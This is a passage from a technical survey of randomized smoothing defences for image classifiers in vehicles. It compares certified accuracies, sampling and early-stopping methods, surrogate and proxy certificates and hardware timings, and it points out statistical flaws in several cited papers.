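Some of this improvement comes from larger networks and more data. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, and the classifier was trained on images outside the standard training set. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with extra data reached 63.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, about the same as the diffusion denoiser's 63.0%. The denoiser had higher clean accuracy, at 88.1% compared with 80.1%.

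Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, addressed the denoiser's mistakes. A denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. When σ is large, this error can make the picture look like something else. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for the noise patterns whose denoised images most misled the classifier, then trained the classifier on those images. With a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues used, they raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 54% to 64% and clean accuracy from 73% to 79%.

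The table compares these methods, with the clean accuracy of the network used at each radius in parentheses:

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4% (12%) | 0% (0%) | – | 3% (9%) | 0% (16%) |
| Noise training | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) | 43% (75%) | 22% (66%) |
| Adversarial training | 56% (65%) | 43% (54%) | 20% (40%) | 58% (76%) | 38% (57%) |
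| Consistency training | 48% (54%) | 41% (54%) | 18% (41%) | 58% (76%) | 38% (52%) |
| Trained denoiser | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | – | 41% (62%) | 19% (44%) |
| Diffusion denoiser | 71% (83%) | 54% (77%) | 13% (60%) | 63% (88%) | 32% (77%) |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on misleading noise | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 29% (68%) | 63% (75%) | 47% (75%) |

The ImageNet figures in the last row come from only 100 images, so the three-point lead at radius 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The leads at 1.0 and 3.0 are larger and more likely to be real. Consistency training looks weak at radius 0.5 on ImageNet partly because Jeong and Shin trained no ImageNet network at σ = 0.25, the noise level that suits this radius.

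### Figures that the proofs do not support

A high certified accuracy is useful only if the certificates are correct. Khilji and colleagues re-examined AuditVotes, a released defence that discards replicas on which the network is unsure. With its own formula, the defence appeared to certify 60.07% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5. When Khilji and colleagues counted the discarded replicas correctly, the figure fell to 32.02%, lower than the 39.17% that the same network achieved without discarding any replicas. They also searched for label changes inside the claimed radius and confirmed them for 12 of 128 images.

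*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness inside the network as well as to the input. It reports 55.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with 72.3% clean accuracy, and presents this as an improvement on leading certified defences. Its main table leaves out the diffusion denoiser, which scored 71.1% at that radius. The table also understates the results of plain noise training. For σ = 0.25, it lists 0% at radius 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues measured 49%. For σ = 0.5, its accuracies at radii 0.5 and 0.75 are almost exactly those that Jeong and Shin measured at 1.0 and 1.5.

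Dhar and colleagues' proof also has a gap. They show that each block of the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, then apply the same limit to a whole stack of blocks. But the constants of stacked blocks multiply, so the proof supports a limit of 4 for two blocks and 1,024 for ten. Certificates that assume a constant of 2 for the whole network could therefore be far too large.

Networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant have also improved. Hu and colleagues report gains of up to eight percentage points over earlier networks of this type on ImageNet at radius 1.0.

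### When many outputs must hold at once

All these results concern one label per image. A driving system must produce many outputs from each frame, and a guarantee for the whole scene fails if any one of them can change. This helps explain why the median-smoothed detector of Chiang and colleagues kept a guaranteed score of only about 4%.

Segmentation networks label every pixel, for example as road, pavement or pedestrian, so a street image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels needs about 2.1 million labels. If the defence tested each pixel separately at α = 0.001, it could issue about 2,100 false certificates per image. A single radius for the whole image would not work either, because the least certain pixel would set it, and pixels on the border between two objects often have nearly tied votes.

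Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, fix the radius in advance and let the defence abstain on individual pixels. A pixel keeps its label only if the defence can show that the label's vote share exceeds a threshold τ. All remaining labels are then stable up to the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). The defence applies a standard statistical correction for the number of tests. The simplest such correction divides α by the number of pixels.

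This correction requires surprisingly few extra replicas, because each replica votes on every pixel and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For τ = 0.75, certifying one pixel takes 25 unanimous replicas, and certifying 2.1 million pixels together takes 75. The radius is small, though, at only 0.17 for σ = 0.25. Fischer and colleagues reported competitive accuracy on real street scenes, but a planner that relies on their certificates must handle gaps in the map. If the gaps lie along the outline of a pedestrian, the planner has to treat those pixels as possibly occupied.

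### Why the guarantee thins out over many pixels

The square root of 150,528, the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour image, is 388. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is 388ε. A certified radius of 1 therefore covers a uniform change of

1/388 ≈ 0.0026,

or 0.66 of one brightness step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The common ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, or eight steps, corresponds to an ℓ2 size of about 12.2. At radius 3.0, the largest in the ImageNet comparison above, the best method certified 29% of images, and even this radius covers a uniform change of just under two steps.

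Small images are easier to protect. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values, so changing every value by eight steps out of 255 produces an ℓ2 change of only 1.74. Jeong and Shin certified 24.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.75, using a network that classified 52.7% of unattacked images correctly. A nontrivial ℓ∞ guarantee is therefore possible at this image size, but with low accuracy on unattacked images.

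One might hope that some other kind of noise would suit ℓ∞ attacks better. Three papers from 2020 show that it cannot help much:

- Yang, Duan and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that vote shares alone cannot give useful certificates for ℓ∞ changes much larger than 1/√d, where d is the number of values.
- Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed that the noise on each value would have to grow with √d.
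- Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, derived how fast the largest provable radius shrinks for a whole family of size measures. For ℓ∞, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

The square root comes from comparing how much the attack and the noise each change a single score. Suppose the attacker raises some values by ε and lowers the others by ε. A base classifier could detect this by subtracting the clean image from a replica, multiplying each difference by +ε or −ε to match the attack, and adding up the results to get a score. The attack raises this score by ε²d. Noise with mean zero and a typical size s per value moves it by about εs√d for at least one pattern of signs, whatever the shape of the noise and even if neighbouring pixels receive related noise.

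The attack is therefore distinguishable from the noise unless s is comparable to ε√d. If s is a quarter of ε√d, a base classifier that compares the score with the halfway point can give label A to at least 80% of the clean image's replicas and at most 20% of the attacked image's, so a vote share of 80% cannot justify a certificate. For the eight-step change on a 224 by 224 image, a quarter of ε√d is 3.0, which is three times the range from black to white.

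The requirement is even higher with Gaussian noise. Even if all 100,000 replicas agreed, certifying a radius of 12.2 would require a noise level of about σ = 3.2, and the diffusion denoiser already loses more than a quarter of its accuracy at σ = 1.0.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, because a network can average neighbouring pixels. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into a 56 by 56 one and divides the noise by four. An object that is recognisable at 56 by 56 with σ = 0.25 should therefore still be recognisable at 224 by 224 with σ = 1. The ℓ2 radius can then be four times larger, but √d is also four times larger, so the certified uniform change stays the same. Higher resolution therefore need not weaken the ℓ∞ guarantee, but it doesn't strengthen it either. The network can't average the noise away if it needs the fine detail,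 for example to recognise a distant sign.

### Shadows and weathered signs

An ℓ2 certificate is most useful against changes concentrated in a few pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1 covers a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 80 steps to each of ten pixels, 25 steps to each of 100 pixels or 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels. It could cover a faulty pixel or a few faint specks.

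Ordinary changes on the road are much larger than the radii certified by any method in the comparison. A shadow that covers a tenth of a 224 by 224 image and lowers the values there by 0.2 changes 15,053 values and has an ℓ2 size of about 25. A faded sign that fills 5% of the image, with colour values shifted by 0.1, produces a change of size 8.7.

The network may still handle both cases correctly. Training photographs contain many shadows, and a driver would hardly call either change an attack. But the certificate does not cover these changes, so the evidence has to come from ordinary testing. This also applies when an attacker deliberately tints a sign or casts a shadow on it.

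### Attempts to get around the limit

The simplest way to reduce the number of values is to shrink the image first. A 56 by 56 pixel image has 9,408 values, so a radius of 1 covers a uniform change of 2.6 brightness steps, compared with 0.66 at the original size. Because averaging 4 by 4 blocks shrinks any ℓ2 change by at least a factor of four, a radius of 1 for the small image also guarantees a radius of 4 for the original. However, shrinking the image removes detail. A pedestrian 20 pixels tall in the original would be 5 pixels tall.

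Dual randomized smoothing, which Xia and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps more of the detail by splitting the image into two smaller ones and smoothing each separately. Dhar and colleagues list 51.8% for it on ImageNet at radius 0.5, but this figure is weak evidence because the same table contains errors. Each half still holds 75,264 values, so changing every value by eight steps produces a change of ℓ2 size 8.6 in each half.

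Another approach, projected randomized smoothing, keeps only the combinations of pixel values that vary most among natural images and adds the noise there. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) found that this enlarges the volume of the certified region by many orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10. In 3,072 dimensions, however, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion, so a huge gain in volume can reflect a small gain in radius. The extra protection is also mainly against changes that hardly occur among natural images. Shadows and fading are natural variations, so the projection leaves them in the image.

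Noise can also vary a single physical quantity, such as brightness or camera position, instead of individual pixels. The certificate then covers only changes in that quantity, but these can be large. A later section examines this approach for camera motion.

Another proposal is to adapt the noise level to each image. Images near a decision boundary would receive little noise, to preserve accuracy, while clear images would receive more, to gain a larger certified radius. This might also make accuracy more even across classes. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) found that the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten CIFAR-10 classes rose from 7.6 to 12.2 percentage points as σ increased from 0.12 to 0.5.

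Súkeník and colleagues show that the noise level can hardly vary at all between nearby images. At σ = 0.5, the noise vector for a 224 by 224 image has a length of about 194, which typically varies by only 0.35 between draws. If a nearby image received 1% more noise, the typical length would rise by 1.9, more than five times the usual variation. A base classifier could recognise the noise level from the length alone and return a different label for each level. At a vote share of 0.999, this can be ruled out only if the noise level at the attacked image is at most about 0.6% lower than at the original on ImageNet, or 4.7% lower on CIFAR-10. Several earlier methods chose the noise separately for each test image without respecting any such limit, and Súkeník and colleagues conclude that those methods' results are not trustworthy.

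They then built a version that stays within the limit, adding slightly more noise to images far from their nearest neighbours in the training set. On CIFAR-10, it certified more images than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because the number of certified images dropped less abruptly at the largest provable radius. At σ = 0.5 it was generally worse. Clean accuracy and the differences between classes did not change significantly. The calculation was too numerically unstable to use on ImageNet.

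## Experiments with fewer replicas or a single pass

Most of the certified accuracies in these benchmarks took 10,000 to 100,000 replicas per image, thousands of times more than a vehicle can run between two camera frames. Some researchers reduce the number by stopping once the votes are decisive, which can preserve the guarantee for each image. Three papers from 2026 replace most or all of the sampling with one pass through a network. Two offer weaker guarantees, and the third reports certificates that its own comparison figures contradict.

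### A different number of replicas for each image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose the number of replicas separately for each image. A pilot run of 1,000 replicas gives a range for the vote share. For each end of that range, a precomputed table lists the smallest number of replicas that should lose at most 0.05 of the radius that 100,000 replicas would certify. The defence uses the larger of the two numbers.

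On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1.0, adapting the number of replicas to each image cut the certification time from 962 to 250 minutes, or from 115 to 30 seconds per image. This adaptive rule used an average of about 26,000 replicas per image, and the average certified radius was 0.958. Giving every image 26,000 replicas took just as long but reached an average radius of only 0.917, and it reduced one image's radius by 0.35. It also certified no images at radius 3.5, where the adaptive rule certified 13.4%. At small radii the adaptive rule did slightly worse, certifying 40.6% of images instead of 41.0% at radius zero.

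The rule gives the most replicas to the clearest images, because their certified radius shrinks most when fewer replicas are used. At σ = 0.5, an image with a known vote share of 0.6 would need about 1,200 replicas, and one with a unanimous vote about 67,000. This suits a benchmark that gives higher scores for larger radii, but a car that needs only a modest radius could stop sampling much earlier on those clear images.

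The published algorithm also has a statistical flaw. Its final count includes the pilot votes, which determined the sample size, and it picks the winning label from that same count. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that neither the sample size nor the label depends on the votes being counted. The effect is probably small, since the pilot supplies only 1,000 of an average of about 26,000 votes. Discarding the pilot votes would remove it and require at most 1,000 extra passes per image.

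### Stopping early at a preset radius

If the designer fixes the required radius r in advance, the defence only has to test whether the vote share exceeds Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, that threshold is 0.841, and 40 unanimous replicas are enough to show that the vote share exceeds it at α = 0.001.

The Clopper–Pearson bound limits the chance of a false certificate to α only if the number of replicas is chosen beforehand. Recomputing the bound after every replica and stopping as soon as it passes the threshold raises that chance, because the running share of votes fluctuates around the true share and the defence stops when it happens to be high. Suppose a label's true share is exactly one half, so that any certificate for it is false. A single check after 100,000 replicas produces a false certificate at most 0.1% of the time. Checking after every replica up to 100,000 raises this to roughly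 3%, and with no upper limit a false certificate is eventually certain. Voráček points out that a developer who finds 100,000 replicas too few also cannot simply draw more and test again, because the first test has already used the entire error allowance α.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, plan a few checks in advance and divide the allowed error rate α among them. With three stages of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 replicas, for example, each stage may use an error rate of α/3. Clear images finish at the first stage and only doubtful ones continue. Dividing α this way only slightly reduces the largest radius that 1,000 replicas can prove, from 2.46σ to 2.41σ. Horváth and colleagues report that their method needs up to 55 times fewer replicas for a preset radius.

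Voráček uses confidence sequences, which give a bound after every replica and limit the chance that any of these bounds is ever wrong. One construction updates the bound only when the number of replicas reaches a power of two. At 2ᵏ replicas it uses an error rate of

α/(k(k + 1)).

These rates add up to α over all k. In the example with a threshold of 0.841, an image on which all replicas agree passes after 64 replicas instead of 40. If the designer allows the same error rate for wrong rejections, an image on which half the replicas disagree can be rejected after 32.

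A second construction is based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each replica at odds that would be fair if the true vote share were 0.841. If the true share is 0.841 or less, the gambler's money cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 units is at most one in a thousand. The defence can therefore certify the image as soon as that happens. In a simple version, the gambler bets as if the share were 0.99:

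- Each agreeing replica multiplies the money by 0.99/0.841 ≈ 1.18.
- Each disagreeing replica multiplies it by 0.01/0.159 ≈ 0.06.

A unanimous vote reaches 1,000 units after 43 replicas, three more than with a single planned check. If one replica disagrees, reaching 1,000 units takes 61 replicas.

Voráček proves that this approach needs the smallest possible number of replicas, up to a constant factor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* measured the betting version at 24.9 seconds per image on ImageNet and ordinary sampling at 123.5 seconds. Their certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was almost the same (45.6% and 45.4%).

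Confidence sequences suit a system with deadlines, because the defence can stop whenever time runs out and still have a valid bound. But the savings are averages, and an image whose vote share is close to the threshold can take thousands of replicas. An attacker may be able to push a frame's vote share close to the threshold, so the car must be able to cope with abstentions. Even when the vote is unanimous, the 43 replicas take about 0.2 seconds at 5 milliseconds per sequential pass, and six new frames arrive in that time.

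The comparison in *RRISE* includes an early-stopping method inspired by Voráček's work. The method checks the votes in up to ten steps and stops when further replicas are expected to add little to the radius. Because it then computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound as if the sample size had been fixed, its real error rate could be up to ten times the stated one.

### Reusing certificates after a model update

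Engineers often compress a network before installing it in a vehicle, by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning). The compressed network is a different base classifier, so the old certificates no longer apply. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reused results from certifying the original network to certify the compressed one, up to 4.1 times faster than starting again.

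The saving is possible because the two networks rarely disagree. If they give different labels on at most 1% of replicas, a label's vote share can fall by at most one percentage point. Showing that disagreement is rare also takes few replicas. Suppose the original network has a proven vote share of 0.95 and the two networks agree on all of 1,000 replicas. At α = 0.001, they disagree on at most 0.7% of all possible replicas. The compressed network's vote share is then at least 0.943, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls only from 0.82 to 0.79. The error rates of the two estimates add up. The method helps a developer who certifies test images before each release, but it doesn't reduce the work per frame on the road.

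### Guarantees for each frame and guarantees on average

With correct sampling, all these methods give a pointwise guarantee. For any particular frame, whatever it shows and however an attacker has altered it, the chance of a false certificate is at most α, and that chance comes only from the random noise.

A marginal guarantee limits only the average failure rate over many frames. If the permitted rate is 5%, and 5% of a car's frames show wet roads at night, every certificate on those frames could be false without violating the guarantee. Waiting for three consecutive frames to agree also helps less than it would if failures were independent, because failures may depend on the scene, and consecutive frames show nearly the same scene.

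### Predicting the vote share with a second network

*RRISE* trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict from a single unaltered image how the replicas would vote. The developer first runs 10,000 noisy replicas of every training image through the base classifier and records the vote shares. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier and is trained to match those shares. In the main version, training adjusts only its last layer.

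Because the surrogate makes mistakes, a calibration step corrects its predictions downwards. The developer takes a set of images that were not used in training and samples replicas of each. For every image, the developer subtracts the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the predicted label from the vote share that the surrogate predicted for it. With 99 calibration images and a permitted failure rate of 25%, the offset δ is the 75th smallest of these differences. On the road, the system runs the surrogate once, obtains a predicted share q, and reports the radius

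σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

If the calibration images and the new image come from the same distribution, the true vote share is at least q − δ with the chosen probability. For example, a prediction of 0.95 with an offset of 0.02 gives a share of at least 0.93 and, at σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.37. If q − δ exceeds one half, the surrogate's label is also the smoothed classifier's label, unless the calibrated bound has failed.

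Before the surrogate can be used, sampling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 500 million passes, which would take 29 days at 5 milliseconds each. Including this initial work, the surrogate takes less total computing time than sampling 10,000 replicas per image after about 50,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel images. A camera at 30 frames per second delivers 100,000 frames in under an hour. Compared with methods that adapt the number of replicas, the surrogate saves time only after about 165,000 to 425,000 images, depending on the comparison.

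The paper's main result is that the surrogate's certified accuracy at radius zero stays within 0.84 percentage points of 10,000-replica sampling. The gap is largest on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, where the figures are 33.91% and 34.75%. On CIFAR-10 they are 70.26% and 70.88%. This comparison permits a total failure rate of 25% for both methods, so up to a quarter of the surrogate's bounds may be wrong. Sampling can meet a much stricter limit at little cost. With 10,000 unanimous replicas, reducing the error rate from 25% to 0.1% lowers the provable radius only from 3.64σ to 3.20σ. For the surrogate, a stricter limit means a larger offset, which quickly uses up the radius. The table shows the offsets and the largest radius that each leaves, even if the surrogate predicts a unanimous vote:

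| Permitted failure rate | CIFAR-10: offset | Largest radius | CIFAR-100: offset | Largest radius | Tiny ImageNet: offset | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.015 | 0.33 | 0.044 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.57 | none | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.76 | none | 0.66 | none |

The reported accuracies do not reflect this loss. With an offset of 0.76, no image can keep a calibrated share above one half, so certified accuracy must be zero by the paper's own definition. Yet *RRISE* reports 33.91% on CIFAR-100 at all four failure rates, and its figures for the other datasets don't change with the offset either. The reported figures therefore seem to measure ordinary accuracy, and the small gap of 0.84 points shows only that the surrogate labels images about as well as the vote does.

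Other figures in the appendix allow a correction in some cases. At a failure rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, no calibrated share can exceed 0.60. The appendix reports that 65.3% of images have a calibrated share between 0.5 and 0.75, and that 84.1% of these receive the correct label, so the certified accuracy is about 55%, not 70%. On CIFAR-100 at a 10% failure rate, the same calculation gives about 24% instead of 34%. At the 25% rate on CIFAR-10, the offset is so small that the published figure may be nearly right.

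The calibration is still useful because it shows when a surrogate is poor. *Accelerated Smoothing* by Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), an earlier method of this kind, had no calibration step. When *RRISE* added one, the earlier surrogate needed an offset of 0.98 on CIFAR-100 even at the 25% failure rate, which left no certificates.

The most serious problem is that attacks deliberately violate an assumption of the proof. It assumes that new images and calibration images can be treated as random draws from the same collection. An attacker can search for a change that makes the surrogate predict a 99% vote for the wrong label when the replicas would vote otherwise, and an offset measured on clean images doesn't limit this error. *RRISE* recommends monitoring or recalibration when the input distribution changes, but neither can keep up with an attacker who designs a new change for each frame.

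Even a correct certificate for a clean frame would not guarantee the surrogate's label under attack. Suppose the surrogate correctly reports a radius of 0.37. The smoothed classifier would then give the same answer after any attack of size 0.1. But the car runs the surrogate on the attacked frame, and the surrogate's label could still change because the proof covers only the smoothed classifier. To benefit from the certificate, the car would have to take its label from a vote over replicas, and it would lose the single-pass speed.

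### Bounding the average rate of false approvals

Zargarbashi and colleagues take the label from a vote and reduce the computation only for the certificate. Their method, ProxC, uses a simple test called a proxy, which adds noise to the received frame once, runs the network on the result, and approves the frame if the score for its label exceeds a threshold λ. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a frame whose label an attack has changed. ProxC limits the average rate of false approvals, to 5% in most experiments.

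To choose λ, the developer collects a few hundred clean images, which need no labels, and runs the full sampling certificate on each. If an image is certified at radius r, no attack within r can change its predicted label, so the proxy cannot falsely approve it. The developer therefore picks the lowest λ at which the proxy rarely approves uncertified images.

This also covers attacked frames, because the proof refers to the unseen clean image behind each one. Whether that clean image would be certified doesn't depend on what the attacker does to it. The attacker can only make the proxy more likely to approve, and since the proxy adds Gaussian noise, the bound from randomized smoothing limits that increase. To keep false approvals below α under every attack of size r, the average rate on clean images must stay below

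Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

For α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, this is 2.7%. The calibration formula counts one additional approval as a safety margin, so with 500 calibration images the proxy may approve at most 12 that are uncertified. The limit becomes much stricter as the radius grows, as these results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet show:

| Radius | Limit on clean images | Certified by sampling | Approved by ProxC | Correct and certified by sampling | Correct and approved by ProxC |
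|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 54.7% | 29.0% | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.5% | – | 41.1% | – |

The empty cells are there because the calibration set was too small. At radius 0.75 the limit is less than one image in 1,200, and Zargarbashi and colleagues used at most 500 calibration images. A variant that uses 20,000 noise samples per calibration image avoids part of this loss. With a diffusion denoiser and a vision transformer, it approved 49.8% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 37.5% for the basic version and 68.4% for sampling. At radius 0.75 it approved 38.9%.

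The certificate takes one pass and the label comes from a vote over 50 replicas, so the total is 51 passes, a 39-fold reduction from 2,000. At 5 milliseconds per sequential pass, this takes about a quarter of a second. In another mode, the defence runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a frame. This mode approved 72.4% of images at radius 0.14 but needed 829 passes on average. It approved more images than sampling alone (70.1%) because the proxy also approves some that sampling would not certify. The variant that needs the least computation takes both the label and the approval from the same noisy pass. It allows up to 5% of frames to be approved with a different label from the one the network gives the clean image.

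In the main test at radius 0.14, the measured failure rate was 2.3%, and it stayed below 5% even under an attack designed for randomized smoothing. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the failure rate with a particular set can be higher. For the vision transformer at radius zero, the rate was 5.8%.

For a vehicle, the main weakness is that the failure rate is averaged over all frames, while an attacker chooses which ones to attack. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control which clean inputs arrive, but somebody with a sticker can target only a sign that is already hard to read. False approvals could then make up less than 5% of all frames and still include every frame of that sign. Zargarbashi and colleagues say that the failure rate can exceed the limit within rare classes, and suggest uses where occasional errors are tolerable, such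 as auditing large datasets or deciding when to compute the full certificate.

Designers who can choose their network can use a Lipschitz network instead. The largest one from Hu and colleagues certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images at the same radius of 0.14, in a single pass and with a pointwise guarantee. ProxC certifies 48.5% and works with an ordinary architecture, but it needs 51 passes and gives only a marginal guarantee.

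### Calculating the effect of noise instead of sampling it

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* proposes to calculate how noise affects the network's output. It says that the method preserves formal guarantees and also works for networks that have never seen noise in training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the network once on the unaltered image, and compute how strongly its internal features respond to a small change in each pixel.
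2. Assume that the features respond in proportion to the noise. The scores for the labels then approximately follow bell curves whose spread can be calculated.
3. Replace these bell curves with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to one.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from this distribution, count how often the winning label has the largest share, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the count.

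The samples in step 4 are fast to draw because they do not pass through the network. For the same reason, the Clopper–Pearson bound applies only to the artificial distribution. It accounts for sampling error in step 4, but not for errors in the first three steps. If the approximation overstates the vote share, drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

The paper's main theorem does not fill this gap because it concerns only step 3, not the assumption in step 2. It bounds the difference between the bell curves and the Dirichlet distribution, but only when the spread is small and up to an unspecified constant. The paper justifies the step 2 assumption for small changes, but a typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 28, whereas changes of length 1 or less are often enough to fool an ordinary network.

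The paper's comparison with ordinary sampling provides a direct test. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5:

| Method and training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, trained without noise | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, trained without noise | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |
| Sampling, trained with noise | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |

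The first two rows cannot both be right. With 100,000 replicas, sampling certifies almost every image whose correct label has a true vote share above about 0.51, yet it certified only 8.4% of images. If the calculated bound were a lower bound on the true vote share, every image the new method certifies would have a true share above one half, and sampling would have certified nearly all of them too. So for roughly 77% of the test images, the calculated bound is higher than the true vote share.

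Near ties cannot explain the disagreement at radius 1.0, because a certificate there requires a vote share of at least 0.977, and sampling would easily certify such an image at radius 0.5. Sampling certified only 0.8% of images at radius 0.5, so at least 74.4 of the new method's 75.2 percentage points at radius 1.0 are false certificates. The contradiction is just as clear on ImageNet, where the new method certified 67.0% of images at radius zero and sampling certified 0.4%. Salman and colleagues had already found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network does no better than guessing under noise, which agrees with the sampling results.

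The appendix does not compare calculated and sampled vote shares, although running 1,000 replicas of each certified image would make this possible. It does report that training the network with noise modestly lowers the method's certified accuracy. With sampling, such training raises certified accuracy from 8.4% to 63.4% at radius zero, because the replicas agree more often. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* attributes the fall to a wider spread of scores, which makes the approximation more cautious. But a useful lower bound should generally rise when the quantity it bounds rises this much.

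The method takes its label from one pass on the unaltered frame, so its high accuracy probably reflects how well the network labels images without noise. An attack that fools the undefended network could therefore also fool this defence, and the frame might still receive a certificate. The method took 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5, and ran up to 494 times faster than sampling on a small embedded board, but these figures do not measure the time needed to produce a valid certificate.

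## Timing measurements and deadlines on vehicle and robot hardware

A data-centre graphics processor can process about 27 altered copies of an ordinary photograph between two camera frames, which is enough to vote on a label but not to certify a large radius. Small robot computers can process a similar number only if the images are much smaller. In a vehicle, voting must also share the processor with other tasks and meet its deadline even on the slowest runs.

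### Replicas per frame

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports how long ordinary sampling with 100,000 replicas takes on three computers. The A100 is a data-centre graphics processor, the Jetson Orin Nano is a small robot board with its own graphics processor, and the Raspberry Pi 4 is a cheap computer that ran the networks on its main processor. Dividing each time by 100,000 gives the average time per replica. A camera running at 30 frames per second allows 33.3 milliseconds per frame. The last column gives the provable radius at α = 0.001 if all the replicas agree.

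| Computer | Images | Network | 100,000 replicas | Per replica | Replicas per frame | Provable radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 123.5 s | 1.24 ms | 27 | 0.75σ |
| A100 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 9.8 s | 0.10 ms | 340 | 2.05σ |
| Orin Nano | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 0.92 ms | 36 | 0.94σ |
| Orin Nano | CIFAR-10 | SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 0.33 ms | 100 | 1.50σ |
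| Raspberry Pi 4 | CIFAR-10 | ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 2.40 ms | 13 | 0.22σ |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | CIFAR-10 | SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 6.91 ms | 4 | none |

Computing these radii uses every replica, leaving none for the pilot sample that normally picks the candidate label. A car could take the candidate from the previous frame instead. The bound would stay valid because the votes on the new frame use fresh noise.

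The paper's own approximation took 2.8 seconds on the Orin Nano with ResNet-110 and 1.4 seconds on the Raspberry Pi with SqueezeNet, so its certificates would arrive 84 and 42 frames late, respectively. They are also unreliable, as the previous section showed.

If the car needs only a label, 27 replicas are enough on clear images. PREDICT returns the leading label if it gets at least 23 of the 27 votes. But the small sample reduces protection. To answer 95% of the time with 27 replicas, the defence needs a vote share of about 0.92, so the designer has to subtract 1.43σ from every certified radius. A frame with a vote share of 0.99 at σ = 0.5 has a certified radius of 1.16, but the 95% answer rate is guaranteed only for attacks up to size 0.45.

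Road signs are the most favourable case. A sign classifier works on a small crop of the frame, so the CIFAR-10 timings are a reasonable guide, and it has about a third of a second to run. In that time, the Orin Nano can run 1,000 replicas with SqueezeNet and prove a radius of up to 2.46σ, if it is running nothing else.

Finding pedestrians requires processing the whole frame. A 1,920 by 1,080 frame has 41 times as many pixels as a 224 by 224 image and about 2,000 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and the work in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. Multiple cameras must also share the processing time, so with six cameras the A100 can run only four replicas per camera instead of 27, fewer than the 11 that PREDICT requires.

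In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) timed a small YOLO detector on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older and larger board, with images of 640 by 640 pixels. The detector processed 66.9 frames per second, or one every 15 milliseconds, which leaves time for two replicas per frame. Their defence, which has no certificate, runs ten randomly generated variants of the detector on each frame, and this reduced the rate to 5.4 frames per second.

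### Batching, memory and energy

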